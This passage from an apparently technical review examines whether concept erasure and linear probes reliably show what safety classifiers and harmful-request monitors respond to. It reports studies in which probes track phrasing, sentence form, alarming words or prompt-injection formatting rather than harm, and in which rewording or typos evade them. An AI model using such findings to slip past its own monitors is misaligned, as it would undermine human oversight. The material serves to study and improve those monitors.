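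A frozen-head test with LEACE thus detects correlation between the score and the concept, whatever its cause. In the example with the 80% and 20% shares, take a perfect score that is 1 for every harmful text and 0 for every harmless one. A share of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the texts are harmful and contain the cue, and half of all texts contain it, so

Cov(s, z) = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The score depends on nothing but harm, and LEACE still changes it.

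The two-coordinate vectors show what goes wrong. Fitted to those texts, LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − 0.6x₂, 0), because it removes from x₁ whatever the cue linearly predicts. A head that reads only x₁ ignores the cue, yet its average scores change as follows:

| Text | Share of texts | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Harmful, without the cue | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
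| Harmless, with the cue | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Harmless, without the cue | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

Four fifths of the texts move closer to the threshold at zero, and the head's accuracy falls from 97.7% to 83.0%.

Neither of the controls in amnesic probing would expose this false alarm. The first control removes a random direction, which changes almost nothing in a vector with thousands of coordinates, so the drop from erasing the cue looks meaningful by comparison. The second returns the cue's labels, which restores performance because a retrained head can add 0.6x₂ back to recover x₁. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' better results show that LEACE does less unrelated damage than INLP, but they don't rule out that BERT's predictions merely correlate with grammatical properties.

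The test can also miss a classifier that uses the cue. The score x₁ − 0.6x₂ has zero covariance with the cue in these texts, so LEACE leaves it unchanged for every input. But adding the cue to a text, with all else fixed, raises x₂ by 2 and lowers the score by 1.2. Such a classifier would be more likely to miss harmful texts that contain the cue.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to balance the data so that the cue is equally common in harmful and harmless texts. Of 1,000 texts with the shares above, 400 are harmful with the cue, 100 are harmful without it, 100 are harmless with it and 400 are harmless without it. Keeping 100 texts from each group leaves 400 in which the cue is uncorrelated with harm. LEACE fitted to those texts deletes x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged, so it changes the score x₁ − 0.6x₂ but doesn't affect the head that uses only x₁. Giving the rarer groups more weight achieves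 the same balance without discarding texts, but the estimates then depend heavily on the 200 texts in those groups.

Balancing one label doesn't balance other features of the texts. If texts with the cue are also longer, erasing the cue may remove information about length, and a classifier that uses length will appear to use the cue.

Another remedy is to test harmful and harmless texts separately, either by computing the covariance between score and cue within each label or by fitting a separate eraser for each. A perfect 0/1 score is constant within each label, so it can't covary with anything there. A nonzero result still needs interpretation, because the labels are coarse. If threats with alarming words tend to be more serious than threats without them, a good graded score will be higher for the threats with alarming words.

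The remaining option is to write *minimally edited pairs* of texts, which differ in the cue and as little else as possible. The average difference in score within the pairs directly estimates the cue's effect, even if the cue correlates strongly with harm in the training data. This method matches the definition of "used" most closely, but it depends on the quality of the edits. For example, changing "Tell me how to pick a lock" to "Could you tell me how to pick a lock?" changes politeness as well as sentence form.

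### How INLP ruined a clean classifier

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue at length against tests of this kind in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They object that methods such as INLP use a probe as a stand-in for the concept, and that probes pick up other features even under ideal conditions.

Their theorem assumes that some coordinates contain only the concept and the others only the main task, and that the concept's coordinates separate its two classes perfectly. The probe is a *maximum-margin* classifier, so its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The probe will give the task coordinates some weight if they also separate the two concept classes among the hard examples, which are those that would be nearest to the boundary if the probe used only the concept's coordinates.

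An example with four texts shows why. Each text is a point (m, c), where the sign of *m* gives the task label and the sign of *c* shows whether the text has the cue. Two texts with the cue are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two without it are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A probe that uses only *c* separates the two pairs perfectly, with the nearest texts at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe with weights (1, 1) also does so, with every text at distance √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favors the probe that mixes the two coordinates, although it is no more accurate.

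INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which turns *m* into (m − c)/2. Before this edit, a task classifier that read only *m* was right on all four texts. Afterward, it gives both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) a score of zero, and its output now depends on the cue. The theorem's term for this is *mixing*. Further rounds can't undo it, and enough of them can shrink every vector to zero.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether trained networks behave this way. They used four tasks, each with a concept to erase:

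- deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept
- detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender
- classifying a tweet's sentiment, with the author's race
- detecting number words in artificial sentences, with sentence length

For each task, they built versions of the data in which the task label and the concept agreed for different shares of the examples, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. They trained a *clean* classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it could not learn the correlation. They then applied INLP to remove the concept, keeping the classifier's head frozen. A sound test of whether the clean classifier uses the concept should find that this removal has no effect.

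On the contradiction task, INLP still reduced the clean classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation above 50%. On the two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. On the artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even without a correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that each of these classifiers used the concept.

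Stopping INLP early didn't help. The team had generated the artificial sentences, so they could change a sentence's length and measure the effect on the classifier's output. With 80% agreement, the task classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any erasure, so INLP had made a classifier that ignored length depend on it.

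They found similar problems with adversarial training, in which a network learns the main task while also learning to defeat a probe for the concept. It left the classifiers using the concept, and on the artificial sentences it introduced some dependence that ordinary training hadn't. To measure dependence where they couldn't edit the text, Kumar and colleagues proposed a *spuriousness score*:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|,

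with both accuracies measured on the examples that break the correlation, such as harmless texts that contain the cue. If a clean classifier is right on 90% of those examples and the tested one on 60%, then ψ = 0.33.

The theorem concerns erasure methods that rely on a probe, and part of the damage is specific to them. In the four-text example, the class means for the cue are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so LEACE would move the texts only along *c* and leave the clean classifier's scores unchanged. But even a more precise eraser like LEACE changes a clean classifier's scores once the cue and the task label correlate, as in the example with the 80% and 20% shares.

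Kumar and colleagues conclude that their results call the whole approach into question, including tests such as amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues had already warned that INLP may remove features that merely correlate with a concept, and urged caution about causal conclusions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that LEACE and mean projection make the technique more reliable. The disagreement is largely about how much the controls prove. If the concept correlates with the task, passing the controls isn't enough. An engineer should also apply the eraser to a classifier known to ignore the concept and confirm that its output doesn't change, as Kumar and colleagues recommend.

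### Cues that a classifier needs

Even with balanced data, a concept may be part of what makes a text harmful. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing it would change a text's label. Its *probability of sufficiency* for a given label is the chance that adding it to a text without that label would produce the label. The paper calls a feature spurious if it isn't sufficient, which covers both features that have no bearing on the label and features that determine it only together with others.

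Alarming words are probably of the latter kind. Replacing "kill" with "help" makes "How can I kill a person?" harmless, so "kill" is necessary for the harm there. It isn't sufficient, because "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless too.

Joshi and colleagues tested one feature of each kind on sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks, added so that it usually accompanied one label. The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences. They fine-tuned a text encoder on balanced data, in which the feature and the label were independent. They then applied INLP to the encoder's vectors and retrained linear heads for the task and the feature, also on balanced data. After about 300 rounds, INLP had removed most of the readable information about word overlap, and task accuracy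 on the hardest group of examples dropped sharply. Removing information about the exclamation marks had little effect.

Because the data were balanced, the correlation in the earlier examples can't explain this difference. Joshi and colleagues argue that necessary features combine with others, much as "not" combines with "good", and that erasing the feature destroys the combination. Given the number of rounds, INLP's unrelated damage may account for part of the drop. The result still suggests that erasing alarming words from a content classifier's vectors could remove information about harm, while erasing exclamation marks would probably be safe.

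They also found that training on balanced data can leave a necessary feature as readable as before. A linear probe identified high word overlap with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 91.5% after balanced training. A classifier that has learned to combine a cue properly with its context may therefore fail an audit that only checks whether the cue is readable.

### Comparing erasure with edited texts

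If edited texts are the better standard, researchers can use them to grade erasure. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose, *LIBERTy*. They specified a causal graph of which concepts influence which others, drew a value for each concept, and had GPT-4o write a text that expressed those values. To produce a *structural counterfactual*, they changed one concept, updated every concept it influences, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same narrative template, the same fictional author and no randomness. The reference effect is the difference between a classifier's outputs on the two texts.

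Toker and colleagues used LEACE on only one of their three datasets, and only with models whose vectors they could access. In that dataset, a classifier infers a disease from a patient's description of symptoms. They used LEACE to predict how the classifier's output would change if the text no longer mentioned a symptom. Its average error was 0.65, where 0 is perfect. They also measured how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text. LEACE scored 0.46, while random ordering would score roughly 0.5.

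The best method in the benchmark searches for a real text that has the changed concept and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original, instead of editing vectors. It measures similarity using the vectors of an encoder fine-tuned for the task. On the same dataset, its error was 0.36 and its ranking score was 0.75.

The correlation problem probably contributes to LEACE's poor result. In this dataset, symptoms correlate with one another because the disease determines them. Erasing one therefore removes some of the vectors' information about the others. Erasing a symptom also removes information about whether the patient has it, rather than marking it as absent. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that edits that switch a concept to another value are more complete and more reliable than edits that remove it, even when the two methods are otherwise nearly identical.

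LEACE did better at identifying which symptoms matter overall. For one model, two of the three symptoms LEACE ranked highest were also in the true top three. Erasure may be good enough to suggest which cues to examine, and edited texts can then be used to measure each cue's effect on individual inputs.

### Silencing a probe's direction

A set of experiments published in 2026 applied a related test to safety probes on open language models, including Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral. The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy, and compared two ways of finding a direction for each behaviour, the difference between class means and the weights of a logistic regression. They tested each direction in three ways. *Detecting* means predicting the behaviour from the vector's component along the direction. *Steering* means subtracting multiples of the direction while the model writes, and *silencing*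 means deleting the component along the direction at every token. Both steering and silencing test whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

Researchers often test only detection and steering, but a large enough push along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Silencing, which deletes the direction, tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Some directions that passed the other two tests failed this one. On Gemma-2, deleting the difference between the means made refusals 3 percentage points more common, while deleting the logistic regression's direction made them rarer. On Llama-3, deleting the difference between the means reduced sycophancy, while deleting the regression's direction had no clear effect.

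The proposed explanation is that the difference between the means can include properties that vary a lot within each class and happen to correlate with the behaviour, such as formality or sentence length. The remedy is to remove the direction with the most variation within the classes, recompute the difference between the means, and use the new direction if its cosine with the old one is below 0.80. On Gemma-2 the cosine was 0.54, and deleting the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. Over 22 combinations of model, behaviour and training stage, this rule found a working direction in all 17 cases where one existed and flagged the other five. The experimenter chose the 0.80 cut-off using the same cases, so it still needs testing on new models.

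A monitor only has to detect harm, so a direction that fails the silencing test can still be useful. But the failure suggests that the probe may be detecting a property correlated with harm, and that correlation may not hold in texts from another source. The failure isn't conclusive, because later layers can restore what an edit removes.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, give an example of such recovery. They used LEACE on the token-averaged output of a network's first block to erase information about how spread out a galaxy looks. The share of variance in this property that a linear probe could predict fell from 0.903 to zero. It was back to 0.909, almost the same as without any edit, after the second block's attention step, which combines information from different tokens. The network had presumably kept the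 information in a form that a linear probe couldn't read from the averaged vectors.

The same thing happens in text models. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. So if an engineer erases a cue at an early layer and the classifier's output stays the same, the classifier may still be using the cue, because later layers may have recovered it. The test is easier to interpret when a linear head reads the edited vectors directly, because the head can't recover the cue.

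### Erasure as a repair

Toxicity classifiers are an obvious candidate for repair by erasure because they often treat mentions of a social group as a sign of toxicity. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier that assigned an 88% probability of toxicity to the text "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged". If erasing identity or dialect from the vectors removed such errors, developers could repair a classifier without training a new encoder.

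The evidence for this is limited and mixed. Holstege and colleagues erased the concept of a comment's language, and refitted toxicity heads worked better when the eraser preserved the covariance with toxicity. The closest result on dialect comes from Kumar and colleagues, who used tweets labeled with the author's race. Their task was sentiment rather than toxicity, and erasing race with INLP reduced the accuracy of a classifier that had never used race to below 60%. LEACE would probably have done less damage, but they didn't test it.

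Greco and colleagues changed the training data instead of the vectors. Their method first finds the words that contribute most to a classifier's predictions. Crowdworkers or a language model then mark the words that refer to protected attributes, such as race, religion and sexual orientation. The method edits the training texts, for instance by deleting those words or replacing them with similar or more general ones, and the developer retrains the classifier. For a BERT classifier of Wikipedia comments, 23% of the most predictive words referred to protected attributes. Retraining reduced the classifier's reliance on these attributes by 60% and raised accuracy by 0.8%.

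The gain in accuracy suggests that the classifier didn't need most of these words. Some may still be necessary in the sense used by Joshi and colleagues, because the word that names a social group can determine whether a hostile sentence is an attack on that group. The measure also counts individual words, so it could miss a classifier's reliance on dialect grammar or spelling.

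## What probes for harmful requests respond to

Editing texts can also show which cues affect a probe that detects harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used this method on probes of open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and concluded that the probes had learned phrasing and alarming words rather than harm. Later experiments support part of that conclusion but suggest that much of the problem lies in training data where harmful and harmless prompts differ in other ways besides harmfulness.

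### Performance on new datasets

Wang and colleagues trained each probe, a support vector machine, on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using the last-layer vector of each prompt's last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

For a harder test, they trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested on three other datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful requests caught. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so every error on it is a false alarm. Across seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests. Three of the models show the pattern:

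| Model | Harmful training set | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTailsEval | 10.5% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
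| Qwen2.5-7B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the harmless ones in Dolly. Even a probe with only a weak signal for harm should flag harmful requests somewhat more often, so something must have systematically lowered their scores.

The probes may be responding to sentence form. Alpaca consists mostly of commands, while ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval consist mostly of questions, so a probe trained on these datasets can separate them by flagging questions. It would then miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose harmful requests are mostly commands, and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues also had two harmless datasets of questions, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, but they used Alpaca for all the tests on new datasets,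 so this explanation is untested.

Wang and colleagues also trained on at most 500 prompts from each dataset, so few that many different linear rules could fit them perfectly. More prompts from the same two datasets wouldn't have removed the difference in form. More datasets might have helped, since Fomin trained probes on many datasets at once and they still ranked prompts from an unseen dataset well. Good ranking doesn't guarantee accuracy at a fixed threshold, but it rules out a general reversal.

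Probing a different layer made little difference. Even at the first layer, where a model has done little processing, probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets but caught only 23% to 33% of AdvBench. Evidently, fairly shallow properties of the text are enough to tell these datasets apart.

### Harmless text with harmful phrasing

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word or short word sequence separately. These were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, and usually above 95%. The words alone therefore nearly separate the datasets, although the probes may not rely on them.

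A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the request's grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". All the edited texts were harmless, but the probes labelled only 8% to 37% of them correctly. After GPT-4o reworded the edited texts from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of those correctly.

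Both figures measure false alarms. The edited texts contain no harm for a probe to miss, so the test does not directly measure blind spots. It shows that phrasing alone can put most of these texts above the threshold, but harmful content may still affect the score. Suppose the phrasing typical of the harmful dataset adds 3 to a probe's score, harmful content adds 2, and the offset is −2. A typical harmful request then scores 3 and its harmless edit scores 1. The probe flags both, so accuracy at a single threshold does not show that removing the harm lowered the score by 2. Comparing each request's score with that of its edited version would. Testing for missed harm requires harmful requests without the usual phrasing, which would score 0 in this example.

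The edits also changed more than the prompts' harmfulness. The instructions to GPT-4o called for harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Ordinary harmless prompts don't read like this, so rewording may have helped partly by making the edited prompts sound natural. It may also have brought them closer in style to Alpaca, whose instructions came from an earlier OpenAI model.

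Wang and colleagues also plotted the vectors along their two directions of greatest variation, and the harmful requests overlapped with their harmless edits. The two classes could still be separable along a direction with less variation.

Their evidence that probes respond to alarming words comes from XSTest, where the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts. They did not test versions of those prompts without the alarming words. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate sample of AdvBench requests. These probes flagged at most 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (1.2%). Even classifiers trained on word or character counts from the same data flagged at most 4.8%. How often a probe flags XSTest's safe prompts therefore depends heavily on its training data and threshold.

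Wang and colleagues regard superficial pattern-learning as inherent to probing, because logistic regression and a small neural network also flagged most of the harmless edits. But all these classifiers had the same training data, which could also explain the result. Other kinds of defence show similar weaknesses. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that in language models fine-tuned to resist prompt attacks, inserting a single string common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%.

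### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, and the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes had missed most of the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues infer that the models can recognise harm and that probes do not use this ability.

The inference is incomplete because a model that answers a question about a request performs computations that it may not perform when it only reads the request. Harm may therefore not be linearly readable at the request's last token, even if the model can identify it when asked. The direct test also left out the harmless edits and XSTest, which would have shown whether the models' own answers depend on phrasing and alarming words.

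David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combined prompting with probing. They followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, and trained the probe on the vector at the end of that instruction. They tested each probe on datasets absent from its training data. Averaged over nine datasets with malicious prompts, the instruction raised AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where AUC was already high. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUC rose from about 0.81 to 0.91.

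The instruction didn't need to mention harm. Asking the model to label the input "A" or "B", without defining the labels, raised probe AUC by 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. Asking the Llama model only to read the message carefully had no clear effect. The result suggests that some of what a model can report about a request becomes easier for a probe to read once the model has to classify it, but David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probes detect harm itself.

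### How matched pairs change a probe

Better training data can prevent a probe from learning a cue in the first place. In a *matched pair*, a harmful text and a harmless one share the cue. Suppose a representation has the form

x = y·h + s·c + noise,

where *y* is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, and *s* is 1 for questions and −1 for commands. The vectors *h* and *c* are the directions in which harm and sentence form move the representation. If the noise averages to zero in each class, the difference between the class means is

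2h + (E[s | harmful] − E[s | harmless])·c.

If every harmful training text is a question and every harmless one is a command, this difference is 2h + 2c, so a probe that uses it as its weights responds to form as well as harm. If each harmful text has a harmless partner of the same form, the c term is zero and the difference is 2h. Logistic regression computes its weights differently, but it also gains little from a cue that is equally common in both classes, unless the cue helps cancel noise.

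Let h = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2), so that form changes the vectors more than harm does. After rescaling, the probe's weights are (1, 2) with mismatched training data and (1, 0) with matched data. Without noise, and with a threshold of 0, the scores are:

| Text | Representation | Mismatched training | Matched training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless command | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
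| Harmful command | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Harmless question | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Both probes correctly classify all texts like those in the mismatched training data. The mismatched probe misclassifies all texts of the other two kinds, even though the first coordinate is enough to identify harm perfectly. The low scores on AdvBench and HarmBench could arise in the same way.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested the effect of matching on a related task, detecting prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Researchers usually train injection probes on runs that contain an attack, labeling the moments just after the agent reads the injected text as positive and all other moments as negative. On such data, a classifier given only conversation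 position and text length reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example: the same point in the same task without the injection, and harmless text in the attack's formatting. They kept the classifier type and the layer the same. The table gives median false-alarm rates over six models for new tasks in applications that the training data covered.

| Examples added to the training data | False alarms without an injection | False alarms on harmless text in attack formatting |
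|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% |
| Same moment without the injection | 22% | 89% |
| Harmless text in attack formatting | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

Examples without an injection mostly fixed the reliance on position but barely reduced the reliance on formatting. The formatted harmless texts did the most to fix the reliance on formatting. A developer therefore has to anticipate a cue before matching on it.

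Matching also lowered the probes' scores in applications that the training data did not cover. At the default threshold, the probe trained with the full set of added examples caught 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. It still separated those attacks from the same moments without an injection better than the standard probe did (AUC 0.85 versus 0.78), so a new threshold could catch some of the attacks it missed.

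### Matched pairs of harmful requests

XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, provides similar training data for harmful requests. Its 250 safe prompts cover ten types, including figurative language, definitions and historical events, and its 200 unsafe prompts cover eight corresponding types.

Tsatsos trained probes on these prompts and tested them on types absent from training. On four base models (models before chat training), the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only baseline reached 0.728. Averaged over the held-out types, the probes beat the baseline by 0.15 to 0.20, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the probes respond to more than the presence of particular words.

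The probes' advantage over the text-only baseline shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. Tsatsos used 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process labeled safe, and 655 that it labeled toxic. The probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the baseline, so their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The advantage was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence intervals of the probe and the baseline overlapped.

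At their default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of harm, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the safe ones, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They separated sensitive topics from ordinary ones much better than they separated harmful requests from harmless ones on sensitive topics. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent errors may instead be mistakes in OR-Bench's labels, which come from its moderation process rather than an independent standard.

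A probe trained on XSTest's pairs may also learn cues specific to those pairs. For example, it can separate a prompt about killing a Python process from one about killing a person by detecting whether the target is a person. That cue doesn't help with an OR-Bench prompt whose safe and toxic readings both involve people.

Schwarz collected 450 pairs of requests that were more closely matched in topic. One request in each pair asks for harmful help and the other asks for help with legitimate work on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had AUCs of 0.701 to 0.860. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes detected some of the difference. But scores varied so much between topics that thresholds catching at least 94% of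 the harmful requests also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

Schwarz then trained new classifiers on the matched pairs, using vectors from three of the models. These classifiers, which included logistic regression, had AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. The distinction was therefore linearly readable from the vectors, but the original probes could fit their training data without using it.

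However, a word-count classifier trained on the matched pairs reached an AUC of 0.955, which suggests that the language models that drafted the pairs used different words for harmful and harmless requests. Wording doesn't account for everything the original probes detected, since word-count and character-count classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had AUCs of only 0.535 and 0.567 on these pairs.

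### Sentence form and refusal

A chat model's refusals also reflect some internal assessment of a request. Researchers have found that several chat models stop refusing harmful requests when a particular direction is deleted from their vectors. This *refusal direction* is not necessarily a measure of harm.

An informal analysis from 2026 suggests that a direction used to probe for harmful requests may track grammatical register, here whether a text is a command or a statement. For each of nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, it computed the differences between the vectors of 15 refusing phrases, such as "I can't", and 15 complying ones, such as "Of course", and took the direction in which these differences varied most. It then measured 80 short texts along that direction, in 20 groups of four, each with a harmful command, a harmless command, a harmful statement and a harmless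 statement. One group paired a tutorial on making a bomb with a tutorial on making a candle, and general statements about bombs with the same statements about candles.

The analysis measured the effect of register and of harm by *partial η²*, which is

(variation due to the factor) / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation).

The average was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for harm. In most groups, the harmless text scored higher than the harmful text. A second direction, computed from pairs of harmful and harmless commands, gave 0.613 for register and 0.006 for harm.

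These results don't rule out that harm is linearly readable. The analysis looked for the direction with the most variation, which needn't be the one that best separates harmful from harmless texts. If it first subtracted the average difference, as standard software for this method does, it discarded the shift that all the harmful texts share. Its main direction also comes from phrases used in replies, while the usual refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests. The analysis also did not test whether removing or adding its direction changes refusals.

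In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested harm and refusal separately. They started with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on related topics, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other forms, including questions and conditional sentences. They trained probes on 70% of the commands and tested them on the remaining requests in every form. In the three models they present in detail, accuracy was around 70% for both commands and the other forms.

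Both classes of training prompt were commands on related topics, so a probe could not tell them apart by sentence form. This may explain why these probes generalized to other forms and those of Wang and colleagues did not. An accuracy of 70% is modest, though, and with about 60 requests per form, chance alone would shift each result by about 6 percentage points.

Refusal did depend on the form of a request. Klerings and colleagues found an internal feature of the model Gemma-2 2B that responds to commands, and amplified it while the model processed requests in other forms. The model then refused every harmful request it had previously answered. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount made it refuse only 18% of those requests. Suppressing the command feature stopped the model from refusing 23% of harmful commands, so form isn't the only influence on refusal. Since the probes'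 accuracy barely changed with form, a refusal direction is a poor substitute for a probe trained to detect harm. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reaches a compatible conclusion, that the refusal direction mostly encodes the signal to produce refusal phrases.

### Reusing a probe on later models

The probes that Tsatsos trained on base models don't depend on chat training, in which developers teach a model to refuse. They ranked prompts about as well on the developers' chat models and on DeepSeek's *distilled* reasoning models, which were trained on text written by a stronger model. On XSTest, AUC changed by −0.006 to 0.027 on the chat models and by −0.011 to 0.010 on the distilled ones. On OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to 0.053 across both kinds.

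The harm direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, turned by up to 35° in these models, but a turn that large has a limited effect on ranking. If the scores in each class are normal with standard deviation 1 and their means are *d* apart, AUC is Φ(d/√2). If the vectors also vary equally in all directions, turning the harm direction by an angle *θ* away from the probe's weights reduces *d* to d·cos θ. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a *d* of 1.81, and a 30° turn reduces *d* to 1.57 and the AUC to 0.87.

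In the distilled models, transferred probes lost less separation than the angles predict. They should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieves, and they kept 88% to 98%. In the chat models, the measured losses did not differ consistently from the prediction.

Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos computed 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the harm direction in every model family. A large angle between two models' harm directions is therefore weak evidence that a probe needs retraining.

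As in Shire and Kim's experiments, false alarms could rise even though AUC was stable. With the same weights and threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's safe prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones.

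## Performance on reworded, misspelled and restyled text

A classifier that responds partly to phrasing should do worse when harmful text is changed in form but not in meaning. Researchers test this by editing texts whose labels they know.

### Functional tests for hate speech

Hate speech research adopted this method with HateCheck, a test suite that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. Most earlier evaluations reported an overall score on held-out data. Such a score can hide particular weaknesses, and the held-out data has the same gaps as the training data. HateCheck divides the task into 29 functions, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, and tests each one with short texts written for it. Some texts express hate in different ways, such as threats or slurs. Others share words with hateful texts but are harmless, such as *counter-speech*, which quotes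 hate to condemn it ("Nobody should say 'I hate immigrants'").

Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial products and transformer models that were close to the best at the time, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The classifiers often raised false alarms on texts that negated or condemned hate, probably because they relied on the hateful words in those texts. The same reliance can also cause misses.

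Later test suites extended HateCheck to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 13,579 texts that passed a check by native speakers. They tested twelve large language models, rather than shallow classifiers, on these languages and on four used in Singapore. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores between 80 and 89.

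The models handled threats and slurs well. Before any fine-tuning, they did worst on counter-speech and also struggled with negated hate, so the false alarms seen in 2021 persisted in much larger models. The models were also less reliable at detecting hate that was only implied, or that named its target in one clause and insulted it in the next.

Functional tests can show whether more training helps, but they can't show which of the four reasons for a miss applies, because they examine only a classifier's output. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained classifiers on the functional tests. The improvement carried over mostly to tests of the same class, and performance on ordinary hate speech data fell.

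Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine of their models on about 44,000 labelled texts, mostly from social media. F1 rose for all nine in Vietnamese but fell for seven in Mandarin. Gemma's F1 rose from 83.1 to 88.7 in Vietnamese and fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. The Mandarin tests include disguised spellings, such as romanised words and characters split into parts, and Ng and colleagues suggest the fine-tuning data contained too few of these.

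### Typing errors

*Latent Undertow* measures how ordinary typing errors affect a probe for malicious prompts. Its corpus has 168,440 texts from 29 datasets, and about a third are malicious: prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), harmful requests and scams. The harmless texts include programming tasks, customer service messages and creative writing. The team trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the last token of the user's message. They used four fifths of the corpus for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this until every text had been in a test set.

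At test time, they made up to five edits to each message:

- replacing a final question mark with a full stop
- adding or removing a final full stop
- capitalising a letter just before a punctuation mark
- replacing a letter in the last word with one from a neighbouring key
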